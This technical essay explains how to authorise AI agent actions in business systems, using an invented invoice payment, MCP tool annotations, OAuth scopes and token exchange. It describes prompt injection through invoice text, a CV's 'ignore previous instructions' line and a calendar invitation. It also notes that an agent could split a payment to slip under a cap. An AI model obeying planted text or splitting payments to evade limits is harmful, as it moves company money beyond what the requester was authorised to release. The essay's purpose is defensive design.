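# Who authorises an AI agent's action in a business system

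## What happens between a request to an agent and a change in a business record?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out some of what the model writes. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent asked to settle a bill can send an instruction to the company's accounting software, which then makes the payment. Companies now connect agents to the systems that hold their payments, customer records, support tickets and staff data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

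In ordinary accounting software, the person who presses the "pay" button has logged in, so the software can check their rights directly. With an agent, several pieces of software sit between the person and the record, and they may run under a different identity. Whether anyone has authorised a change then depends on what information each piece passes on and which one checks the person's rights.

### The parts and the order in which they act

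The person who makes a request is the acting subject, on whose authority the operation is to happen. For scheduled work, the acting subject is a registered service. A person types her request into the agent host, the application that runs the conversation, and the host passes it to the language model. The model produces only text and can't act on other systems directly. Some of that text is a structured call that names an operation and supplies its inputs. The capability layer is the software that describes the available operations to the agent and carries its calls to other systems. The business system holds the records and carries out the operation. There ought to be an enforcement point, where a permit, a refusal or a hold takes effect, before the business system commits any change, but nothing in the chain guarantees that one exists.

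The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes one widely implemented form of the capability layer. The protocol is an open specification for connecting language models to outside systems. The host starts several clients, and each client communicates with exactly one server, a program that exposes the operations of a system such as a database or an accounting package. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs. This prevents one server from reading what the user told another, but it also means that a server receiving a payment call does not have access to the conversation that led to it, unless something else passes that information on.

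An exchange usually starts with discovery. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a name for each one, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects. The sample in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather service with one input, a location. The model picks the tool and supplies "New York", the client sends both to the server, and the server returns a temperature for the model to put into words. Tools in this design are "model-controlled": the model may choose and invoke them on its own reading of the conversation, though the specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call. (A tool's entry can also carry annotations, which are the server's own claims about how the tool behaves.)

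### Invoice 4417

In this invented example, the same messages lead to a payment. An accounts clerk is authorised to release payments of up to €5,000. She asks an agent to pay invoice 4417, which is for €12,400. The agent's service credential, a secret that identifies its software to the accounting system, allows it to pay any invoice. The supplier wrote the invoice file, which contains the words "pre-approved, low risk".

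1. The clerk types "Pay invoice 4417". The host sends her sentence to the model together with the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model lacks the amount and the payee, so it writes a call to read the invoice. The capability layer fetches the file, and the file's whole text joins the conversation, including the sentence about pre-approval.
3. The model writes another call, this time to pay.
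4. The client passes the call to the server, which compares it with the schema. The call is well formed, so it goes through.
5. The server forwards the payment to the accounting system and presents the service credential.
6. The accounting system recognises the credential, finds that its holder may pay any invoice, posts the payment and marks the invoice as paid. The result travels back, and the model tells the clerk that the job is done.

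The call in step 3 might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": { "invoice": "4417", "amount": 12400, "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

It does not mention the clerk. Every component worked as its builders intended, yet she released a payment of nearly two and a half times her limit. An enforcement point anywhere between steps 3 and 6 could have stopped the payment if it had both the clerk's and the agent's identities and her €5,000 limit.

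Servers under the Model Context Protocol must validate their inputs and "implement proper access controls", but the €5,000 rule has to come from the company. When a tool rejects a call over a business rule, the client should pass the error to the model so that the model can adjust its inputs and try again. This helps when a date is in the wrong format. But after a refusal over an amount, the model may well try again with a smaller amount, so the check has to work on every attempt.

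### Identity, permission and the check in between

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines the terms needed to describe what went wrong. Authentication is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation is granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives such grants, and so the unit of accountability. In business systems the grant covers operations as well as information. By these definitions, the accounting system correctly authenticated the agent in step 6, and the agent had a grant to pay, but the system never established who the clerk was or what she was allowed to do.

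The same paper lists principles for designing protection mechanisms, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints for a university security course. Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. A credential that can pay any invoice is more than an agent needs while it serves a clerk with a €5,000 limit. It may be what the agent needs when it serves the finance director an hour later, which is one way such credentials come about. (Token exchange, by which one service obtains a credential for acting on a particular user's behalf, is one attempt at a way out.)

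Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder, in the page that Levchenko reprints, conclude from this that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The payment call above doesn't provide one. They also conclude that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. Checking the clerk's authority when they log in to the agent in the morning is therefore not enough to authorise a payment in the afternoon.

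They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule grants it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. In agent systems, the corresponding practice is to fail closed, which means refusing when identity, policy or evidence is missing or when no component can check it.

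Modern systems usually have one component decide whether to allow a request and another enforce the decision. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) gives the standard terms. The policy decision point evaluates explicit rules against one request and its context, and returns an answer. The policy enforcement point enforces that answer by constraining access. For invoice 4417, the decision point needs the clerk's limit, the amount and the rule that connects them, while the enforcement point needs only the answer and a place on the request's path where it can block the payment.

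That account describes reading: the system settles which documents a user may see, then assembles them into a prompt. A payment can't be fully checked in that order, because the payment call doesn't exist until the model has written it. A check before the model runs can limit what the model reads, but a second check has to follow once there is a payee and an amount to judge. More generally, Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's choice to call a tool is a proposal, and that the surrounding system still has to authenticate the parties, decide whether to allow the call, enforce that decision and keep a record.

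### The confused deputy

The invoice was paid under a valid right, but that right belonged to the wrong party. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy named this failure after an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He called the story "nearly true".

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how customers used the programming language, and Tymshare had given it a licence to write files in a system directory called SYSX so that it could store them there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system let it write over the billing records.

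Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own licence. The compiler could not specify which authority should apply to which file. Hardy rejected the obvious repairs because a ban on output to SYSX would block people with legitimate access to that directory, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

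His remedy was the capability, in an older sense of the word. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket which proves that the holder may access the object it names. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would keep its own ticket for the statistics file. The compiler could then no longer apply its own right to a name that the customer had supplied. A capability declaration in an agent system states that an operation exists, but it doesn't prove that anyone has the right to use it.

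In the invoice case, the agent is the deputy, the clerk corresponds to the customer, and the service credential corresponds to the compiler's licence. Like Tymshare's operating system, the accounting system receives a valid licence with no indication of whose request it serves. The clerk need not have meant any harm, and may not have looked at the total.

An agent is also harder to fix than a compiler. Surapani and colleagues note that it chooses actions probabilistically, depending on its prompt, and draws its authority from several people and services at once. The harmful request can reach an agent inside an email or a document, whereas Hardy's customer had to type it as a command.

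### Text that works as an instruction

In a prompt injection, a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction from someone who has no access to the recruiter's system.

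Web developers met a similar weakness in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed it by keeping commands and data apart so that the database engine can't confuse them. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and that process doesn't inherently separate commands from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and tells designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. His forecast is a judgement, and researchers are still working on the problem. But even if he is too pessimistic, there is still a case for checking payments outside the model, because when a credential can pay any invoice, even a small chance that a supplier's text sways the agent is worth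 worrying about.

The sentence in invoice 4417 is a mild example. It gives no order, and the supplier may print it on every invoice out of habit. But if the model skips a question to the clerk because of it, or copies it into a call as the reason for paying, text from outside the company has had the effect of an instruction.

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that would lower a model's privileges to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, an agent that had read invoice 4417 could do only what the supplier can do in the company's accounts, which is nothing. The rule is safe, but applied strictly it would also block payment of every honest invoice, because an agent generally has to read an invoice before paying it. The authority to pay has to come from a component that the supplier's text can't influence.

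### Five layers of authority

Surapani and colleagues, whose work is a narrative review of 89 sources, sort the parties to a call into five layers.

| Layer | Party | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human user, the source of legitimate authority | The clerk, with her €5,000 limit |
| 1 | The operator, which configures the agent, sets policy and issues credentials | The company, which set the limit and also issued a credential that ignores it |
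| 2 | The orchestrating agent, which plans the task and picks the tools | The agent the clerk writes to |
| 3 | Sub-agents that take on parts of the task | None here; a separate payments agent in a larger system |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, which carry out the operation | The accounting system and the store that holds the invoice file |

Authority should narrow, or at least not widen, as it passes from a person to an agent. In the invoice case it widens, because the clerk's authority is limited to €5,000 and the agent's has no limit.

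An agent needs authorisation to reach an endpoint, and the endpoint may return text that nobody in the company wrote or vetted. In the survey's example, an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and the messages in it can contain an attacker's instructions. The same is true of the invoice store. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of any task. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it may flow. Both are needed to decide on a call.

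They work through a constructed case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send her salary information to an outside address. When the agent proposes to look up the salary, the enforcement point refuses because the user delegated only the reading of her calendar. It also refuses when the agent proposes to send the email. Neither refusal depends on anyone recognising the request as malicious. The case was worked through on paper, not tested in running software. The invoice is harder in one respect, because the clerk did ask for a payment, whereas nobody asked the calendar assistant to send email. The payment is therefore part of the clerk's task, and only the amount exceeds her authority.

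Invoice 4417 therefore requires four decisions. The scope determines which operations and records this call may touch on the clerk's behalf. The risk class determines how serious a €12,400 payment is, and so which checks apply. The approval is a recorded decision by somebody entitled to release the payment. The audit record shows who asked, who decided and what the accounting system then did. The supplier's sentence already contains a risk class ("low risk") and a claim of approval ("pre-approved"). The model can supply the scope through the invoice number and amount it writes into the call. It can also supply the audit record, if somebody files its closing summary to the clerk as the account of what happened.

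## What does declaring a capability settle, and what does it leave open?

Before the model can call `pay_invoice`, the server in front of the accounting system has to declare that the tool exists. The declaration settles the tool's name, the inputs it takes and sometimes the effects that the server's developer claims for it. The server sends it out during discovery, when nobody has yet asked for a payment, and the same text may serve everyone in the company. For the invoice example, it could look like this:

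```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "title": "Pay a supplier invoice",
  "description": "Pays an open supplier invoice and marks it as paid.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice":  { "type": "string" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR"] }
    },
    "required": ["invoice", "amount", "currency"],
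    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

### Name, description and schema

The client puts the tool's name into every call. The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 recommends that tool names be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a `pay_invoice`. The servers' own names don't reliably tell them apart. *mcp_types*, the reference for the protocol's official Python types, describes the information a server gives about itself as self-reported and unverified, and rules out using it for security. A company rule that lets an agent call `pay_invoice` therefore has to specify the server by an identifier the company can authenticate.

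The title is for display to people, and the model uses the description to work out which tool fits the request.

The input schema is the most exact part. With the schema above, a server can reject a call that omits the amount or gives a negative one. It can also reject a call with an extra field such as `"approved": true`, because `additionalProperties` is false. The release candidate announced in May allows alternatives and conditions in input schemas (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a developer could require a purchase-order number whenever the amount exceeds €1,000.

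A developer could write the clerk's limit into the schema as a maximum of 5,000 on the amount, but that cap would also bind the finance director. The server could give the two of them different versions of the schema if it can identify the user. Even then, a model that hit the cap could pay invoice 4417 in three calls, of €5,000, €5,000 and €2,400, and each call would satisfy the schema.

### Four hints about behaviour

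The last part of the declaration holds the annotations. Four of them describe what the tool does, and all four are optional.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false |
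| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open set of outside parties, as a web search does | true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only when `readOnlyHint` is false. The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them assumes that a tool without annotations may destroy data, have further effects if the same call is repeated, and reach outside parties.

In the declaration above, the hints for `pay_invoice` have these default values, so a client that follows the defaults would learn no more than if the hints were omitted. A tool that pays €3 parking fees and one that completes a €3 million property purchase could carry the same four values.

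The hints also describe payments poorly. A payment adds an entry to the ledger, so an honest developer might count it as additive and set `destructiveHint` to false, even though the company may never get the money back. A developer who believes the accounting system blocks a second payment of the same invoice could set `idempotentHint` to true, and a client might then repeat the call after a network failure. If the developer is wrong, the company pays the supplier twice.

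### Why clients must treat hints as untrusted

In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain how the protocol came to have hints that clients may not be able to trust. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every property a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it, based on what the client knows about the server. Under the July specification, clients still "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers".

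The server's developer writes the hints, and nothing in the protocol checks them against the tool's code. A malicious developer can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files. This does the most harm when the client skips a safeguard, such as a confirmation dialog, for tools marked read-only. A false `destructiveHint: true` only gives the user an unnecessary warning.

Clients have to decide for themselves which servers to trust. According to the March post, most trust any server the user has installed. That seems a weak basis for trusting a tool that pays money. Trusting a server also helps only with facts that its developer knows. The company's own accounting server can have accurate hints and still lack any information about the clerk's limit.

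If a client trusts the server, it can use the hints to skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn before a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check an open-world tool's output for text from outsiders. Much of this was still planned when the maintainers wrote. No client let users filter tools by their hints, and none showed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest thing in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

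The maintainers counted five open proposals for additions. GitHub and OpenAI had jointly drafted annotations for trust and sensitivity after finding gaps in production, and another draft offered a broader set for governance and user interfaces. The other three were single flags: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. Several of the proposals respond to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a session in which an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls some of that content may then get the agent to send the data out. How dangerous an email search tool is depends on which other tools the agent has. With richer annotations, a client could detect that a session combines all three abilities and ask for approval from then on.

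By April, a list of active proposals from the Model Context Protocol (2026) also included a draft on checks before a call. The interest group behind the draft was asking whether annotations should be able to change between calls, which would let them reflect the facts of a particular payment more closely. The group can only recommend changes, and the Python types for the July specification still define the original four hints with their original defaults.

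A useful test for any such proposal, from the March post, is whether it describes a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation must be true to be useful, it is a contract, and the maintainers want it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime instead. The €5,000 limit is a contract, because a limit that held for only most servers would be worthless to the company.

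### What the declaration lacks for invoice 4417

Even with a trusted server and accurate hints, the declaration lacks four facts that the decision on this payment requires:

- Who is asking. The clerk and the finance director may receive the same declaration, and the schema has no field for either of them. Adding one wouldn't help much, because the model would fill it in.
- Which invoice. The schema asks for a string. The number 4417 arrives only with the call.
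- What state the invoice is in. It may be open, in dispute or already paid, and only the accounting system has the current answer. The Model Context Protocol (2026) made lists of tools cacheable in its July release, so the client may be working from a copy. The sample list in the specification has a lifetime of five minutes, which is plenty of time for a colleague to pay the invoice.
- Which limit applies. The €5,000 belongs to the clerk's role in the company, and the developer of the server may never have heard of it.

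### OAuth scopes and the fifty-dollar refund

Companies often rely on OAuth scopes to limit what an agent can do. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving an application a token, which is a temporary credential with limited rights to use an account in another system. The token's scope field lists those rights, often as short strings.

The scope `billing:write` consists of a resource and a verb. At a company whose support staff may refund customers up to $50, a token with this scope covers a $4,900 refund as well as a $49 one. It may also cover a change to the customer's payment details, since that is a write to billing too. The company's rule depends on the kind of write, the amount and the role of the person asking, and the scope includes none of these.

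A narrower scope, such as `refunds:create:max50`, would enforce the ceiling on a single refund. But a support worker could still have the agent issue ten refunds of $49 to the same customer. To prevent this, some component has to check earlier refunds when the agent makes the call, because the authorisation server may have issued the token long before then. The company would also need a separate scope for each ceiling, currency and customer group.

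### Health records: a scope on top of the clinician's rights

Health care has tried both finer scopes and a clear division between scopes and rights. HL7 is the standards body behind FHIR, a format for exchanging health data. Its SMART framework uses OAuth to connect outside apps to electronic health records. HL7's *App Launch*, currently at version 2.2.0, provides a way to delegate all or some of a user's permissions to an app. It does not model the user's own permissions, which remain in the record system's permission management. HL7 designed the framework to work on top of that system.

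In version 2.0.0 of HL7's *SMART App Launch*, since superseded, the scope `user/*.cruds` lets an app create, read, update, delete and search every type of record, but only as far as the user can. A doctor who isn't allowed to open a colleague's psychiatric notes can't open them through the app either. The app might be refused an operation that its scope appears to allow, or its search might succeed with some results left out. An agent that summarises those results may have no sign that anything is missing.

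A scope that starts with `system/` is for software that runs without a user, such as a monitoring service. Its limits come from a policy that the record system's operator set in advance for that client. The service credential in the invoice case resembles this kind of scope, although a clerk was behind the request. Under an arrangement like `user/`, her €5,000 limit would have applied if the accounting system had identified her as the user and checked it.

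HL7's scopes can permit more than a clinical task needs. An app that only needs to add blood-pressure readings requests `patient/Observation.c`, which also lets it add any other kind of observation. In version 2.0.0, HL7 added filters for narrower requests, such as one for laboratory observations only, but treated the more elaborate filters as experimental because record systems may have trouble supporting them consistently. HL7 also warned that a token can contain so many fine-grained scopes that it no longer fits in a web request's headers, which some servers limit to 8 kilobytes.

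How much to put in the token is thus partly an engineering choice. In FHIR Chat's *SMART Scopes to authorise a client, a user or both?* (2019), John Moehrke wrote that systems typically combine the app's rights with the user's, though designers could use the app's rights alone. Patient consent can be a third input. He argued that having the authorisation server make more of these decisions separates duties more cleanly but makes the result harder to encode in a token. The business rule for refunds is similarly hard to encode.

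### A profile for one deployment

Tool declarations come from developers, who can't know how each company will use their tools. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, organisations can describe what an agent is able to do but often have no consistent way to determine what it is allowed to do in a given workflow. To address this, the playbook proposes a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile.

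Each profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for invoices and for travel bookings needs two profiles. A profile's seven sections cover identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, evaluation evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs. The section on authority sorts what the agent might do into permitted, conditional and prohibited events, and assigns a checkpoint and an approver to each event with serious consequences. The section on controls is complete only when every limit on the agent's authority has a technical enforcement point. Companies should also list each connection made through the Model Context Protocol, its scope, and the conditions for revoking it.

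For the invoice agent, the two documents would differ like this:

| | Tool declaration | Deployment profile |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The server's developer | The company that deploys the agent, with the agent's developers |
| What it covers | One tool, for any client | One agent system in one workflow |
| What it contains on payments | The inputs are an invoice number, an amount and a currency | Payments within the requester's limit are permitted; larger ones need the finance manager's approval; changes to bank details are prohibited |
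| When it changes | When the developer changes the tool | At a scheduled review, or when the agent's tools, scope or authority change |

The profile would have stated the rule that the clerk's payment broke, but it isn't a decision on that payment. It contains the condition "within the requester's limit", and nobody can fill in the requester, her limit and the amount when the company signs the profile, perhaps months before the invoice arrives. Without a check of that condition, a signed profile would not have changed what happened to invoice 4417.

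The Forum recognises that documenting an agent's limits does not enforce them. It wants profiles to develop into version-controlled, machine-readable policy that software can apply while the agent runs. It drew the model from working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and presents it as an early contribution towards a standard. The model is therefore supported by practitioners' experience rather than measured results, though the narrower claim that a company must write down its limits before software can enforce them needs little testing.

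### Why hiding a tool does not protect it

One shortcut is to leave `pay_invoice` off the list when the clerk's agent requests the list of tools. The July specification allows a server to vary its list according to the authorisation presented with the request, for instance by returning only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A shorter list is useful because a model is less likely to call a tool that isn't listed.

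But leaving a tool off a client's list doesn't by itself stop the client from calling it. A call contains the tool's name and some arguments, and nothing in it proves that the tool was on the list. A name like `pay_invoice` is easy to guess, and it could also come from an old copy of the list, the vendor's documentation or a sentence in a supplier's invoice. If the server checks the caller's rights when it builds the list but not when a call arrives, anybody with the tool's name and a working connection can pay an invoice.

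For this reason the specification separately requires servers to implement access controls. It gives similar advice about handles, the identifiers a server uses to recognise a shopping basket or an open transaction across calls. A handle is "a name, not a capability", in the older sense of that word, and a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller is authorised to use the handle. By the same reasoning, knowing a tool's name does not authorise a caller to use it.

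The July release makes one such check easier. Clients that connect over the web must now repeat the tool's name in a request header, so a gateway between client and server can refuse calls to `pay_invoice` without parsing the body. Servers reject the request if the header and body don't match. Developers can also have inputs copied into headers, but only text, true-or-false values and whole numbers, so the amount in the example would have to be in cents. The gateway could then compare the amount with a limit, but it would still need to find out that the request came from the clerk.

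### The case for richer declarations

Declarations are still useful. A company's policy may require approval for every destructive tool, but its software can apply that policy only if something identifies those tools. An agent may have access to hundreds of tools from many developers, and classifying each one by hand is slow. The developers know best what their code does, so their declarations are a sensible starting point for the classification.

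Accurate hints from trusted servers would also let a client ask for confirmation only before risky calls. When a server leaves out its hints, the cautious defaults make a harmless lookup appear as risky as a payment, so a client that follows them will ask each time. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals. Under the July specification, a server can also interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, said in the release post that the company's tools would use this before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data.

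The March post partly answers the objection that hints may be false, arguing that they needn't be perfectly trustworthy if a policy engine compares them with other evidence. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* goes further by proposing registries of vetted servers, whose reviewers check annotations against the source code. Stacklok is a vendor, but its proposal is plausible, particularly for a company that writes its own servers and can review them before use.

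The party responsible for the data should assign the risk class. It can respond to a declaration by adding checks, or by dropping a check that it has made optional for vetted tools. If the accounting department has classed payments as high-risk, `readOnlyHint: true` on a payment tool should trigger an investigation of the server, and payments should stay high-risk.

For invoice 4417, an accurate declaration could have produced a prompt showing the clerk the supplier's name and the €12,400 total. She might have noticed the total and stopped, or she might have clicked "yes" because the invoice was genuine and she wanted to pay it. In that case, the prompt would have recorded the consent of someone who had no right to release the money.

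## On whose authority is the agent acting, and how does the business system know?

The accounting system can apply the clerk's €5,000 limit to invoice 4417 only if it can identify the request as hers. It has to do this from the credential sent with the call. Companies give agents credentials in roughly three ways.

An agent can use the clerk's delegated authority by presenting a token that identifies her. It can have its own registered identity, with rights that the company grants it much as it would an employee. Or it can log in through a service account that it shares with other agents and programs, and that usually has enough rights for all of them.

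| Arrangement | What the accounting system receives | What it can refuse | Can the clerk pay €12,400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | The clerk's identity, and the agent's if the token contains both | Anything beyond the clerk's rights, or beyond the agent's if it knows the agent | No, provided the system checks her limit |
| The agent's own identity | The agent's identity | Anything beyond the agent's grants | Yes, whenever the agent's limit is high enough |
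| Shared service account | The name of the account | Only what the account itself may not do | Yes, if the account can pay that much |

The agent that paid invoice 4417 had its own identity and permission to make any payment. Lowering its payment limit would also have restricted what the finance director could pay through it. Giving an agent its own identity works well when it does the same narrow job for everybody, such as filing receipts, because the job doesn't depend on each person's limits.

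When several agents share an account, the accounting system can't block one that misbehaves without blocking the others, and its log shows the same account name for every payment they make. Companies presumably tolerate this because a single credential is quick to set up and works with older software that can't accept a token for each user.

*Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) describes an IT operations agent that orders from an outside vendor without involving the procurement department. Authenticating the agent doesn't show whether it bypassed the purchasing process. Madhira uses hypothetical scenarios rather than real incidents, but the payment of invoice 4417 failed in much the same way.

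Delegated authority has a weakness too, because an agent with the clerk's full authority can do everything she can, including things that have nothing to do with invoices. It therefore helps if the accounting system knows both identities, since it can then apply both sets of limits. Suppose the company caps the agent at €10,000 per payment, whoever is asking. The most that the agent can pay is then the smaller of the two limits:

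- for the clerk, min(€5,000, €10,000) = €5,000;
- for a finance director with a limit of €50,000, min(€50,000, €10,000) = €10,000.

Neither of them could pay invoice 4417 through the agent. The director could still pay it herself in the accounting software.

### Exchanging the clerk's token

*RFC 8693* defines token exchange, an OAuth extension that provides a standard way to obtain a token containing both identities. A program sends one token to an authorisation server, the service that issues OAuth tokens, and receives another that is suitable for a particular system.

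The invoice example assumes that the accounting system runs its own tool server, so one token works for both and only one exchange is needed. That exchange could go as follows.

1. The clerk signs in to the agent host through the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. The host receives a token about her, known as the subject token.
2. The host sends the authorisation server the clerk's token together with an actor token, which identifies the agent. It also names the accounting system as the place where it wants to use the result, and asks for the OAuth scope `payments:create`.
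3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and applies its policy. The clerk's token may contain a claim called `may_act`, which names the party entitled to act for her. If that claim names a travel agent and the invoice agent is asking, the server has grounds to refuse.
4. If the server agrees, it returns a new token and usually its lifetime. When the scope differs from the one requested, the server has to report this as well.
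5. The host attaches the new token to the payment call, and the accounting system checks it.

The host should also authenticate itself in step 2. The standard leaves this to each deployment, but Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

The new token could be a JSON Web Token, a set of named claims that the issuer signs. Decoded, it might contain this:

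```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk-0382",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://accounting.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1791381600,
  "exp": 1791381900
}
```

| Claim | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer | The company's authorisation server |
| `sub` | Subject, on whose behalf the call happens | The clerk |
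| `act` | Current actor, who is using the token | The invoice agent |
| `aud` | Audience, the system that should accept the token | The accounting system |
| `scope` | The OAuth scope | Creating payments |
| `iat`, `exp` | Time of issue and expiry, in seconds since 1970 | 14:00 and 14:05 UTC on 7 October 2026 |

The amount and the €5,000 limit are both missing. The call includes the amount, and the accounting system finds the limit by looking up `clerk-0382`'s account. When the agent used its service credential, the system had no clerk's account to look up, so it could not find the limit.

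The exchange happens once and doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the clerk's original login ends at 14:01, the payment token generally works until 14:05 unless the company has built a way to revoke it. The lifetimes in Jones and colleagues' examples range from one minute to one hour. Shorter lifetimes seem preferable for payments, though they require more exchanges.

### Delegation and impersonation

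The token above expresses delegation, so the agent keeps its own identity while it acts for the clerk. In impersonation, the recipient can't tell the agent from the clerk. The visible difference between this token and an impersonation token is the `act` claim.

With impersonation, the accounting system would still have looked up the clerk's limit and refused the €12,400 payment. But it would have made the payment requested by the finance director's agent. The token would have named only the director, so the system would not have applied the agent's €10,000 cap. The system also couldn't require extra confirmation for payments started by an agent, because it couldn't distinguish them from the director's own.

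A company can end up with impersonation without choosing it. A request that includes a subject token but no actor token can't produce delegation. Even when the request includes both tokens, the authorisation server decides whether to put both identities into the token it issues. If a company relies on limits for agents, its accounting system should therefore refuse any token that arrives by the agents' route without an `act` claim.

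Impersonation is still useful with older systems that would ignore an `act` claim. An authorisation server can also restrict it to a narrow scope, a short time or a single use. For invoice 4417, impersonation would have been much better than the service credential.

### Routing connections through the identity provider

Many companies rent their accounting software from a vendor that runs its own authorisation server. The clerk can usually connect an agent to the software by signing in and clicking "allow". The company's identity provider handles her login to both the agent and the accounting software, but not the connection between them. As a result, the company may have no central list of the agents that can reach its accounts, and no single place to revoke an agent's access.

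Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose to route these connections through the identity provider. Their design is also known as Cross App Access. It builds on token exchange and works in four steps:

1. The clerk signs in to the agent through the company's identity provider, and the agent receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent asks the identity provider to exchange this statement for a grant addressed to the accounting vendor's authorisation server. The identity provider issues the grant only if company policy lets this agent act for her there.
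3. The agent presents the grant to the vendor's authorisation server, where it also authenticates itself, and receives an access token.
4. The agent calls the accounting system with the access token.

The vendor still controls its own tokens, and its server can reject the grant or allow less than it contains. The clerk no longer has to agree to each connection, because an administrator has agreed for her. For payment systems this is probably an improvement, since the money belongs to the company, not the clerk. The identity provider can also require her to authenticate again before it issues the grant.

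In one of the draft's examples, a grant lasts five minutes, but the access token the agent receives for it lasts 24 hours. If the company dismisses the clerk at noon, a token issued that morning could still work in the evening, unless the accounting system checks her account status on every call.

The design also doesn't fully specify agent identity. A grant may contain an `act` claim, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for it to later extensions. They require a client identifier, which names the application, and caution that the application's identity can't be used as the actor's. If one application runs forty agents for a company, all forty may share a client identifier, and there would then be no way to apply a cap to the invoice agent alone.

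The current draft, dated 21 May 2026, belongs to the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The task force publishes internet standards, but its drafts are valid for at most six months and can change at any time. Two of this draft's three authors work for Okta and Ping Identity, which sell identity services.

The Model Context Protocol has adopted the approach before the standard is final. According to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026), the protocol's team has promoted its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension to stable status. Staff sign in once and can then use every approved server without further consent prompts. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* explains that the extension lets a security team manage access to servers in one place. The extension is optional, and clients must explicitly support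 both it and the protocol's other authorisation extension, which is for background services. A company therefore can't assume that it has this control just because its agents use the protocol.

In the project's announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog, Tom Moor of Linear, a software company, called the automatic setup after one login "pretty magical". Automatic setup also means that an agent may connect to the accounts without its user noticing, so administrators should review the approved list with that in mind.

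### From a token to an account

The vendor's authorisation server has to connect the person in the grant to an account in its own records. A mistake here would apply somebody else's limit, perhaps a much higher one. Parecki and colleagues set out checks that the server has to make first. For the invoice case they amount to this list:

1. The issuer is one that the vendor has agreed to trust for this company, and the signature is valid.
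2. The token's type marks it as a grant of this kind. An ordinary sign-in token won't do, because the identity provider meant it for a different recipient.
3. The audience is this authorisation server and no other.
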